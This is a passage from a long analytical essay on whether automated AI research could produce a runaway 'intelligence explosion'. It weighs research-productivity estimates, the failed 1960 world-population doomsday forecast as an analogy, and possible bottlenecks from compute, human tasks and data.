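Even an exact value of r would not give a date. Since e equals β × (r − 1), the forecaster also needs β, which is harder to estimate. Erdil and colleagues found that American research effort and productivity rose so closely together from 1948 to 2014 that the 67 years of data are about as informative about λ and β separately as three independent observations. The data could not even rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. In computer vision, the 90 percent interval for β runs from 0.2 to 4.1. If r were exactly 1.44 and efficiency started growing at 1.00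 a year, t* would be ten years away at the low end of that interval and seven months away at the high end.

Eth and Davidson rely heavily on these estimates, so their own don't independently confirm them. They add a rough estimate for algorithms in general. Efficiency grew by a median of 28 percent a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent. This gives an r of 4, but the same method gave a result three times too high for chess. They then raise their estimates because efficiency figures leave out some improvements, such as new abilities and better ways of using a trained model. Their best guess is an r of roughly 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where computing power stays fixed, since growing computing power may have made past discoveries easier. These adjustments are reasonable, but they are judgments, and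 each is about as large as the difference between an r that produces a runaway and one that produces a slowdown. Forethought later settled on a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, and gave about a 60 percent chance that progress would speed up after its initial jump.

For language models, the systems most likely to automate AI research, the estimate of r depends on what counts as research effort. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI first counted published papers. Their central estimate of r was then above 1, and higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning. Their second measure combined OpenAI's staff, which grew at a rate of 0.85 a year, with its computing power, which grew at 1.3, and gave computing power about two thirds of the weight. Efficiency grew at about 1.1, so r works out at roughly 0.96. Both measures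 leave out relevant work, such as academic research that OpenAI's staff drew on, and Ho and Whitfill think a further correction for scarce computing power could put all their estimates below 1.

On this evidence, a forecaster should take both a runaway and a slowdown seriously. The estimates are a reason not to be sure that r is far below 1 for AI software, as it seems to be for the American economy, but they don't justify predicting a date.

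### Why modellers do not expect the infinity

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says that probably nobody who works on these models thinks A would become infinite. A fixed stock of chips presumably has a limit to what it can do, even with perfect software. At that limit r is zero, because no amount of research would bring another improvement. If r starts above 1, it must therefore fall below 1 before the limit is reached, and progress slows from then on.

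Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Eth and Davidson see no reason for it to be just above the level of the first AI systems that can replace human researchers. Humans are presumably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible. Eth and Davidson also expect such systems to use far more computation in training than a human brain uses before adulthood, which would leave a lot of room for greater efficiency.

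Even a distant limit can affect growth early. Forethought's simulation puts a ceiling on software and lowers r by the same amount with every doubling, until r reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose the first forecaster's r of 1.33 and t* of five years are combined with a ceiling 40 doublings up, which is about a trillion times the starting level and well within the range Forethought considers. Then r falls to 1 after only ten doublings, when A has risen about a thousandfold. Growth peaks at around 2.3 times its starting rate. A rises a thousandfold in 4.1 years, compared with 3.75 without a ceiling, but takes about 8 years to rise a millionfold, compared with 4.7.

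Much of this depends on r falling in equal steps, an assumption that Forethought admits could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. If r stayed near 1.33 until A was close to the ceiling, the original curve would remain a good approximation for much longer. Either way, a forecaster who adds a ceiling has to guess both its height and how r falls as A rises, and these guesses affect the forecast long before A reaches the ceiling.

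The Jones equation has another flaw at extreme values. It sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so a large enough staff could produce any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill consider this implausible, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Close to t*, the equation assumes a staff this large.

Modellers claim only that there could be a substantial stretch before t* in which a hyperbola describes progress better than equally simple curves, such as an exponential. That stretch could be short in years and still cover most of the progress. In the five-year example, A takes three years to rise its first hundredfold, 1.2 years to rise the second, and less than six months to rise the third. If the equation failed half a year before t*, it would already have described a 100,000-fold rise.

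People could also test this claim without waiting for t*. If e is 0.2, each doubling should take about 13 percent less time than the last, so the fifth should take a little over half as long as the first. If β is 0.85 instead, the fifth should take about 15 percent longer than the first.

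## A hyperbolic forecast whose date has passed: world population and 13 November 2026

Nobody has fully automated a field of research yet, so nobody can check a growth model's date for AI against events. The nearest thing to a test is a forecast of world population. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. That date has passed, and there are about 8.3 billion people, according to HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*.

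The forecast ended badly, but for its first three decades the curve stayed within about 12 percent of the real population.

### The equation and the reason for it

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population levels off. Von Foerster and his two colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, thought people were different because they can communicate. People who cooperate act almost like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger team may play better. So the three let the growth rate rise with the population:

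growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

N is the number of people, and a and k are constants to be estimated. This is the runaway equation for AI with people in place of efficiency and 1/k in place of e. Its solution is

N = K ÷ (years left until the singularity)^k

where K is another constant. The data were 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to 1960. The best fit put the singularity at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, with k at 0.990 and K at 179 billion. The estimates typically lay within about 7 percent of the curve. Since k is so close to 1, the population on this curve always doubles in about half the time remaining.

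The forecast date of 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but its margin of error, five and a half years, is too wide to identify a day. The 13th was von Foerster's birthday. MacEachern points out in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician. Given that training, and because he defended the paper with a straight face, it is still unclear how much he meant it as a warning and how much as a joke. The paper did contain a serious proposal to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level.

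"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" made its best argument for the curve with a thought experiment. Given the equation and the population figures available in his day, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Each error is roughly an eighth to a quarter of the time then left. That would be a remarkable record if the equation had existed in Charlemagne's day, but the people who chose it had already seen the eleven centuries of data that followed.

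The curve also fails for the distant past, because it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and colleagues pointed this out and suggested that the equation loses its meaning when there are too few people to communicate.

### Ahead of schedule, and already slowing down

Critics expected the forecast to fail quickly. Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* in 1962 that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability" (quoted in The Week, *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, 2026). But the mathematician James Serrin checked the forecast in 1975 and the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby checked it in 1987, and both found the population on or ahead of the curve. Umpleby titled his paper "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (Umpleby, *Papers on World Population*).

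The table compares the equation with rounded estimates of what happened, mostly from the United Nations.

| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth rate on the curve (% a year) | Actual growth rate (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
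| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 | 34 | 0.9 |

Umpleby's title was accurate, but the forecast's equation requires a growth rate that never stops rising. The actual rate peaked at about 2.3 percent in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), more than twenty years before Umpleby's 1987 paper. By about 1975 it had dropped to the rate the equation required. The population stayed ahead of the curve because it had earlier grown faster than the equation required.

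World population fell behind the forecast only around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still has it ahead in 1994. The two numbers were so close then that the date depends on whose estimate one uses. Either way, someone watching the growth rate would have seen the forecast failing almost two decades earlier than someone watching the total.

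The forecast is still wrong after allowing for its margin of error, which extends to 2032. Even if the singularity moves later by twice the margin, to 2037, and the other constants stay the same, the curve gives about 13 billion people for 2024.

### When the growth was hyperbolic

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that a single hyperbola covered about three hundred years of population growth, not the two thousand that von Foerster's group assumed. He plotted 1 ÷ N against time, which turns a simple hyperbola into a straight line that hits zero at the singularity and makes any bend easy to see.

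From 10,000 to 3000 BCE the population grew roughly exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then sped up, following a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the year 3130. Around 1700 the population switched to a much steeper hyperbola that would have reached infinity in 2030, but it departed from that curve after 2000. Yakovenko attributes the switch around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels.

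This undermines the story about Charlemagne. Based on Yakovenko's data, a forecaster in 1700 with a long population record and a good equation would have been off by about eleven centuries, because the trend that produced the 2026 date was just starting.

Yakovenko's own forecast also looks too mechanical. He replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062 that mirrors the rise. The 2026 figure of 8.3 billion is already above that peak, although he used World Bank data, which run slightly lower than the UN's. The decline would average 75 million people a year, but only a little over 60 million people die each year now, so at that number of deaths the population could not shrink so fast even if births stopped. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*.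 Its demographers build their projections from births and deaths, which is a better basis than assuming that the fall will mirror the rise.

### Why the feedback stopped

The economist Michael Kremer explained the feedback in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the population. Better technology then feeds more people. As long as families grow until food runs short again, the population rises in step with technology, and the average person stays about as poor as before. The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to the population, which is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1. In Jones's terms, λ is 1 and β is 0, so ideas never get harder to find.

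Kremer had evidence for the first link that doesn't depend on fitting a curve. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut five populations off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, in order of size. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, the smallest of the five, had died out. Five cases aren't many, and the regions differed in other ways, such as Eurasia having more animals worth domesticating, but the order is what Kremer's theory predicts.

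The second link broke. As people got richer, they stopped using the extra income to raise more children. IBTimes UK lists easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, and the move to cities among the causes. Death rates had fallen first, which is why the population rose above the forecast curve in the 1960s. Birth rates then fell too, and the world rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and colleagues had asked for almost exactly this cut, though they had imagined a deliberate control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat."

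The critics of 1960 had mostly worried about a different limit. Demographers pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, but the doubling time on the curve doesn't get that short until the middle of 2025. A stricter limit is the growth rate of the Hutterites, a North American religious community known for very large families, which grew about 4 percent a year in the early twentieth century. The curve reaches 4 percent in 2002. So a forecaster who accepted the equation and allowed for biological limits would have trusted it for about forty years after changes in people's behavior had started to slow growth.

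### Whether anyone could have known in 1960

World totals gave no hint. The growth rate was still rising in 1960, and the population was above the curve.

The totals could at least have shown that the date was less certain than its margin of five and a half years suggests. Yakovenko cites a later study in which curves with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 all fit data up to 2000 decently once the exponent was adjusted. A web demonstration, *End of the world in 2026?*, suggests trying a singularity around 2100 with k at 1.17. That curve also looks reasonable on the chart, but it has the population growing at 0.8 percent a year in 1960, less than half the true rate.

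Data from individual countries gave a much better hint. French families began having fewer children around the time of the Revolution, and by the 1930s several rich countries had birth rates too low to replace their populations in the long run. In 1945 the demographer Frank Notestein described this as a general pattern in which death rates fall first and birth rates follow as a country modernizes. Von Foerster's group chose world totals partly because they even out local fluctuations and migration. That is usually sensible, but here it also hid the countries where the second link no longer held.

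Demographers who worked from births and deaths did better. In 1958 the United Nations projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, which was very close. The doomsday equation gives 6.9 billion. The UN's success was partly luck, though. Births had risen again in the United States and several other rich countries after the Second World War as incomes climbed, so in 1960 it was reasonable to doubt that prosperity would keep families small. The demographer Peter McDonald told ABC News that fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead.

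### The same curve fitted to economic output

Output is population multiplied by output per person. Output could therefore have kept growing hyperbolically after population stopped doing so, if growth in output per person had sped up enough to compensate. So far it hasn't. The world economy grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1960s and has mostly grown more slowly since.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which David Roodman wrote in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy, fits a hyperbolic model to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. The model includes random shocks, so it produces many possible futures instead of one curve. Output becomes infinite in about 2047 in the median future, and the dates in the others are spread over decades. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, though he didn't expect output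 to become infinite.

The random shocks in Roodman's model of output improve on a forecast of an exact date, because they show how much history could vary even if the equation is right. But they also allow a forecaster to attribute half a century of slower growth to bad luck. Falling birth rates explain at least part of that slowdown, and the model has no term for them.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus tested for changes that should appear if computers were about to make growth explode, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for owners of capital as machines replace workers. Most of the tests were negative. Capital's share was rising, but so slowly that the explosion would be on the order of a century away. Tests like these can reveal that a mechanism needed for explosive growth is absent, which a fitted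 curve can miss. But his data stop before companies began using language models for research, so the tests show that no singularity was near in the 2010s but provide little evidence about the years since.

The early numbers in all of the very long series are partly guesses. Modern estimates of the world's population in the year 1 run from about 170 to 400 million. Von Foerster's equation gives 95 million, below that whole range, though for 1700 it gives 580 million, almost exactly Yakovenko's figure for 1693. Estimates of ancient output are even less reliable, because economists often get them by multiplying a guessed population by an assumed subsistence income. The long hyperbolas in population and output are therefore not independent evidence.

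The economist Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the early figures are too poor to distinguish one long hyperbola from a few periods of steady growth separated by jumps in the growth rate. For forecasting, a single hyperbola suggests that acceleration is normal and the slowdown since the 1960s is the exception, whereas a few jumps suggest only that growth has sometimes moved to a faster rate, for reasons that may not recur. Yakovenko's break around 1700 fits the pattern of jumps somewhat better, although he finds that growth accelerated both before and after it.

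### Turning money into researchers

The AI researcher Paul Christiano and the blogger Scott Alexander concluded that AI could restore the broken link between output and the number of inventors. Through most of history, more output meant more food, then more people, and so more inventors. With industrialization, much of the growth in output came from machines instead of more people. A tractor raises output as an extra farmhand would, but it doesn't invent anything, so the extra output stopped producing extra inventors. If AI systems could do research, money would buy inventors again, and hyperbolic growth could resume even if the AI was no smarter than people.

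It could also run much faster than before. A child takes two decades or more to become a researcher, and no large population has grown much faster than 4 percent a year. A company with spare chips can start another copy of an AI researcher almost at once.

For this to work, the AI has to do essentially all of the research. If people still have to do some essential part of it, more money buys something closer to a tractor. The money also has to buy enough chips to outrun the growing difficulty of the problems. Suppose that each 1 percent gain in efficiency earns its owners enough to add m percent to the computing power they use for research. Then the exponent e, which is λ − β when computing power is fixed, becomes

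e = λ × (1 + m) − β

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.9, raising m from 0 to 1 raises e from −0.3 to +0.3, so progress speeds up instead of slowing down. The turning point is m = 0.5. Money could therefore produce a runaway where better software alone would not, but only if more efficient AI earns a good deal more outside the laboratory and chipmakers can meet the extra demand.

Even then, growth may not accelerate as quickly as it once did. While the population followed its hyperbola, e was about 1 and each doubling took half as long as the one before. If e were 0.3, each doubling would take about four fifths as long as the one before.

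The owners would also have to keep spending the money on research. Parents in rich countries could have fed more children than their ancestors did, but they chose to have fewer. Companies and governments that grew rich from AI might likewise prefer to spend their money on something other than faster AI. A growth model that assumes a fixed share of spending goes to research would not predict this.

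## Bottlenecks: what happens when research also needs computing power, people and data

An owner who keeps spending on research has to pay for computing power for experiments as well as for researchers. AI companies find out whether an idea works mainly by training models with it, and a chip running an experiment can't run an AI researcher at the same time. The equations so far had no term for experiments. If experiments are a bottleneck, meaning an input that limits output however much the other inputs grow, a million brilliant AI researchers might make progress only a few times faster than today's staff.

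### The CES function and its ceilings

Economists usually represent such limits with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. For AI research, it combines research labor, L, and the computing power available for experiments, K, into a single research input, R:

R = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R then takes the place of L in the Jones equation. The weight a is the share of the research budget initially spent on computing power, and ρ (rho) reflects how easily one input can replace the other. K and L are measured in units that make both equal to 1 at the start, so R also starts at 1.

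Suppose AI labor becomes unlimited while K stays at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero and R cannot exceed a^(1/ρ). With equal weights (a = 0.5), research input rises at most 32-fold if ρ is −0.2, about 6-fold if it is −0.4 and 2-fold if it is −1. If ρ is zero or above, R has no ceiling. At exactly zero, the function becomes K^a × L^(1−a), the Cobb-Douglas function.

Published estimates usually give the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If computing power becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to staff, a cost-minimizing company will use about σ percent more of it per employee. The two inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. The table shows research input as a multiple of its starting value, with equal weights and fixed computing power.

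| ρ | σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | 1 million times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

Equal weights probably overstate labor's role. Ho and Whitfill gave computing power about two thirds of the weight, which lowers the ceiling from 32 to less than 8 when ρ is −0.2. Because of duplicated effort, a 32-fold rise in research input makes progress only 8 times faster when λ is 0.6.

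Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when a runaway is still possible. If σ is below 1, AI labor alone can't cause one unless ideas get easier to find as they accumulate (β below zero). They find that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set one off without AI. If σ is above 1, the old condition applies again and λ only has to exceed β. If σ is exactly 1, (1 − a) × λ has to exceed β, so r must be above 1 ÷ (1 − a). With two thirds of the weight on computing power, the threshold for r is 3 instead of 1. This correction could put all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates on the side of a slowdown.

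### Weak links

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) based their case for strong bottlenecks on a 1967 observation by the economist William Baumol. Industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly take up more of it. Growth may therefore depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve." They still allowed for explosive growth if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

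Charles Jones, one of the three, also devised the research equation used throughout these forecasts. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls inputs that are hard to improve "weak links." Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet. People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they did in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times as productive because they still have to decide what the computer should calculate.

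Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), whose author edits the journal that published Jones's essay. If ρ is −1, unlimited free software would make the economy only about 2 percent larger (1 ÷ 0.98). The same summary describes an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, which is half of all economic inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent. With equal weights, the CES function limits the gain to 19 percent only if ρ is about −4, which makes the inputs much harder to substitute than in any row of the table above.

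Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, compare the argument with American data. They estimate that private-sector productivity would have lost 87 percent of its growth from 1950 to 2023 if businesses had automated no new tasks, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. In their simulations, AI that continues the historical pattern raises economic growth to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only because the last weak links disappear. The paper is preliminary, and it relies on what they call a "heroic" measurement, which uses answers from ChatGPT's research tool about which tasks businesses automated in each year.

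These numbers describe whole economies, which include physical work such as farming and trucking. An AI laboratory does most of its research on computers, so it may have fewer weak links. A forecaster would want an estimate of σ for AI research itself.

### Four laboratories and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of four AI companies. Their 27 observations, each for one company in one year, cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Since σ describes how a company responds to prices, they tested how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing power.

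The first version of the model assumes that research needs computing power of any kind. The estimate of σ is then 2.58, which makes computing power and labor strong substitutes and removes the ceiling. The second version assumes that research needs experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, so the scarce input is the number of such experiments that its research chips can run. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

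The same purchases can give both answers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the price of computing power halves and a laboratory buys four times as much of it, while its staff and wages stay the same. Computing power per employee has quadrupled in response to a twofold change in relative prices, so σ is 2. But suppose the laboratory's largest training run has also grown eightfold. If an experiment is defined as a run of the largest size, each one now costs four times as much as before and the laboratory can run half as many per employee, so σ is 0.5.

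The real laboratories followed roughly this pattern. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, large experiments became more expensive, and wages fell as a share of spending. When companies spend a growing share of their budget on something, they are treating it as a substitute for staff if it is getting cheaper, but apparently can't do without it if it is getting more expensive.

Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both versions. The first version uses better data. But if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't change the estimate, and the estimate changes drastically.

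The second version has a serious problem of its own, because it assumes how much computing power each company used for research. Companies rarely disclose this figure, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of the computing power used for training, for every company and year. They took the ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The assumption also keeps the number of large experiments each company could run constant in the data, so it is hard to trust an estimate of how companies respond to changes in that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong.

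The best direct evidence ranges from no substitution for computing power to so much that computing power hardly matters. I don't think forecasters should change their forecasts much in either direction because of it.

### Estimates borrowed from factories

Skeptics of a runaway have also relied on estimates from other industries. Economists put σ for labor and capital in American manufacturing at about 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. Epoch AI argued that at this value, a runaway in software alone would end before efficiency improved tenfold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson, who wrote the earlier report with Eth, explains why he doubts that such numbers apply. The economic estimates he knew of run from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply maximum speeds of about 2 to 100 times today's pace.

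His simplest objection is that the data cover too small a range. In a typical study the ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold, whereas fully automated research could raise it by many orders of magnitude. Most studies also look at the short run, and longer-run estimates tend to be higher. Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because producers need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks.

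These are good reasons to distrust the estimates, but a function nobody has tested at such extremes could be wrong in either direction. New research methods may also need experiments of their own, which would slow the reorganization.

Davidson also points out that factory data measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one, and their median answer was sixfold. That is slightly more than a ρ of −0.4 allows with equal weights, even with unlimited labor. If the eight are right, the manufacturing estimate is too pessimistic for AI research, though eight guesses are weak evidence.

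Davidson bases his own estimate of ρ on how much faster software would improve if a company suddenly had unlimited superintelligent researchers. They could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimize every piece of software. He finds a maximum below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. He admits that a skeptic could accept a lower maximum. His estimate comes from his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, not from measurement.

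Davidson's last objection is that a CES function with a negative ρ may have the wrong shape for research. In such a function, the scarcest input limits output, but research may offer several ways to reach the same result, only one of which has to work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists some of these ways, including better extrapolation from small experiments and approaches that rely less on computing power. Skeptics reply that such gains run out, since a laboratory can eliminate wasted experiments only once. After that, it needs more experiments for each new idea, because ideas keep getting harder to find.

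Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI software could improve by a factor of at least 100,000 in under a year without more hardware. He measures the improvement by how much extra computing power would have had the same effect on training. He also thinks it makes little difference early on whether ρ is −0.2 or 0. The table only partly supports this. With ten times the labor, research input is similar at both values, but with a thousand times the labor it is already three times higher at 0 than at −0.2.

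### When better algorithms stretch the same chips

The CES function gives the amount of research a company gets in a given month from the labor and chips it has that month. It can't forecast growth by itself, although much of this debate treats it as if it could, because new ideas may change what the same chips can do by the next month. If a better algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a given model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that kind.

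A forecaster can include this by putting the CES function inside the Jones equation and multiplying K by efficiency, A, as the equation already does for AI labor. Doubling both inputs doubles research input, so A comes out of the brackets and the equation becomes

new ideas per year = δ × R₀^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

where R₀ is what research input would be if A were 1. The exponent on A is the same as it was without any bottleneck. A runaway again requires only that λ exceeds β, whatever the value of ρ.

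Davidson uses the same point against the skeptics, who had assumed that an essential input was fixed. They can reply that research may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. If so, a better algorithm doesn't let a laboratory run more of these experiments on the same chips, because it improves the largest runs and the experiments by the same factor.

Davidson answers that the world can run fewer such experiments than a decade ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is strong evidence against a σ of zero, at which no amount of hiring could have made up for the lost experiments. It is much weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7 or 0.8, since the laboratories were hiring quickly and the extra staff could have compensated for the shortage. A company could also stop enlarging its models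 for a while and use better algorithms to train equally capable ones with less computing power.

There is a plausible middle case. Most experiments involve training models, while AI researchers only have to be run, and the two kinds of efficiency may improve at different rates. Suppose that each time AI researchers become twice as cheap to run, experiments get cheaper by only a fraction θ (theta) of a doubling. If ρ is negative, experiments eventually become the scarcer input, and the excess exponent is

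e = θ × λ − β

With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.6, a runaway requires θ to be above 0.75.

Forecasters can try to estimate θ by dividing the growth rate of training efficiency by the growth rate of efficiency in running models. Ho and Whitfill's figure for training was about 1.1 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate of 1.17 for running models, based on the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. These figures put θ at about 0.94, well above the threshold. But they come from different models and periods, and Tadepalli notes that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

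### The experiments that Ho and Whitfill propose

Ho and Whitfill think that forecasters have already learned most of what they can from historical statistics and should now run experiments. The most direct experiment would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and count the improvements each one finds. If those with a tenth of the computing power found nearly as many as the others, computing power would be a weak bottleneck. Setting the budgets randomly would avoid a problem in the data from the four laboratories. A company that expects a lot from its research may buy more chips and hire more people at the same time, so its purchases don't show what either input contributes.

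Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing algorithms in small training runs and then in successively larger ones, to see how often those that do best at a small scale still do best at larger scales. Other experiments would vary algorithms and training data separately to measure how much each contributes to software progress. They don't expect these experiments to settle the question. A test at the largest scale takes as much computing power as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run it.

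Nobody appears to have published a randomized test of computing budgets by late October 2026. Tadepalli, writing on 27 October, still cited Whitfill and Wu's 2025 paper, whose estimates of the relationship between computing power and research labor range from perfect complements to substitutes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives small gains in small training runs and large gains in big ones. This example shows that a laboratory relying on small experiments could underrate an important idea, but not how often that would happen.

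### The tasks left to people

Even unlimited chips wouldn't remove every bottleneck if some research tasks still needed a person. Tadepalli models research as a set of tasks that all have to be done, some by AI and the rest only by people. As AI takes over tasks, the whole human staff moves to the ones that remain. If people are needed for a share h of the tasks and AI labor is unlimited, research can reach at most

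h^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the staff could do alone, where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The ceiling is then about 6 times if people are needed for half the tasks, 370 times for a tenth and 130,000 times for a hundredth.

A runaway therefore requires h to shrink fast enough, but not to reach zero. It is hard to check whether h is shrinking that fast, because no laboratory has published a full list of its research tasks. Anthropic sorted its work on models into 378 categories and rated how far AI had automated each, but released only the totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's data on how long its tasks take people. He calculates that each doubling in the length of task AI can complete automates about 60 percent of the work that still needed a person. He attributes slightly less than half of the growth in task length to software and the rest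 to additional computing power. At those rates, software progress alone would cut h by about two thirds each year and raise the ceiling roughly twentyfold.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in published research. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of them. In 37 percent, the only obstacle was that AI labor became cheaper too slowly. In 7 percent, it was that people were still needed for too many tasks, and in the remaining 7 percent, both obstacles were present. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of a runaway. His model leaves out the computing power used in experiments, and adding it as a possible bottleneck could lower the percentage but not raise it.

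The result for human tasks depends on the assumption that only length makes a task hard. In the model, AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. A short task, such as deciding which of two surprising results to believe, might need a person long after AI can finish programming jobs that take weeks. If a tenth of research were like that, h would stop at 0.1 and the ceiling at 370, regardless of METR's trend line.

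### Scarce data

Data could be a bottleneck at a different stage. In the framework of Cunningham and colleagues, laboratories use experiments and AI labor to improve algorithms, and use data to turn the algorithms into capable models. A laboratory with excellent algorithms might still produce disappointing models if it is short of data.

Limited data may not be a serious bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite work from 2024 arguing that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that a better algorithm has the same effect as more data. If so, each improvement would let researchers get more out of a fixed stock of data, just as they can run more experiments on a fixed stock of chips when each experiment needs less computing power.

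Ho and Whitfill leave open the possibility that much of what forecasters count as progress in algorithms was really progress in data. Laboratories may have built better models partly because they chose or collected better training data. If so, AI systems doing research with the same data as before would improve models more slowly than the historical trend suggests, unless they could produce good data themselves. Hardly anyone has measured how much data contributed, so there is less evidence about data than about chips or people.

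### Forecasting when ρ is unknown

A forecaster who doesn't know ρ can still calculate a finite limit on efficiency for each of several possible values. With λ at 0.8, β at 0.6 and a starting growth rate of 1.00 a year, efficiency became infinite after five years in the equation without a bottleneck. Suppose instead that AI labor becomes unlimited on the first day but the laboratory can't run any more experiments than before. With equal weights, efficiency after five years is then at most 660 times its starting level if ρ is −0.2, 72 times if it is −0.4 and 21 times if it is −1. Without any AI labor, it would have risen 10-fold. These limits assume that each experiment still needs as much computing power and that revenue doesn't pay for more chips.

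The model also predicts that, for any negative ρ, people are the tighter limit at first and experiments later. When AI can do only a few research tasks, the remaining human tasks set a very low ceiling, which rises as automation spreads. It passes the ceiling set by experiments when people are still needed for about half of the tasks if ρ is −0.4, a quarter if it is −0.2 and 7 percent if it is −0.1. These percentages are rough because the two ceilings come from separate models. Anthropic reported no work without a person in the loop in September 2026, so people were probably still the tighter limit there.

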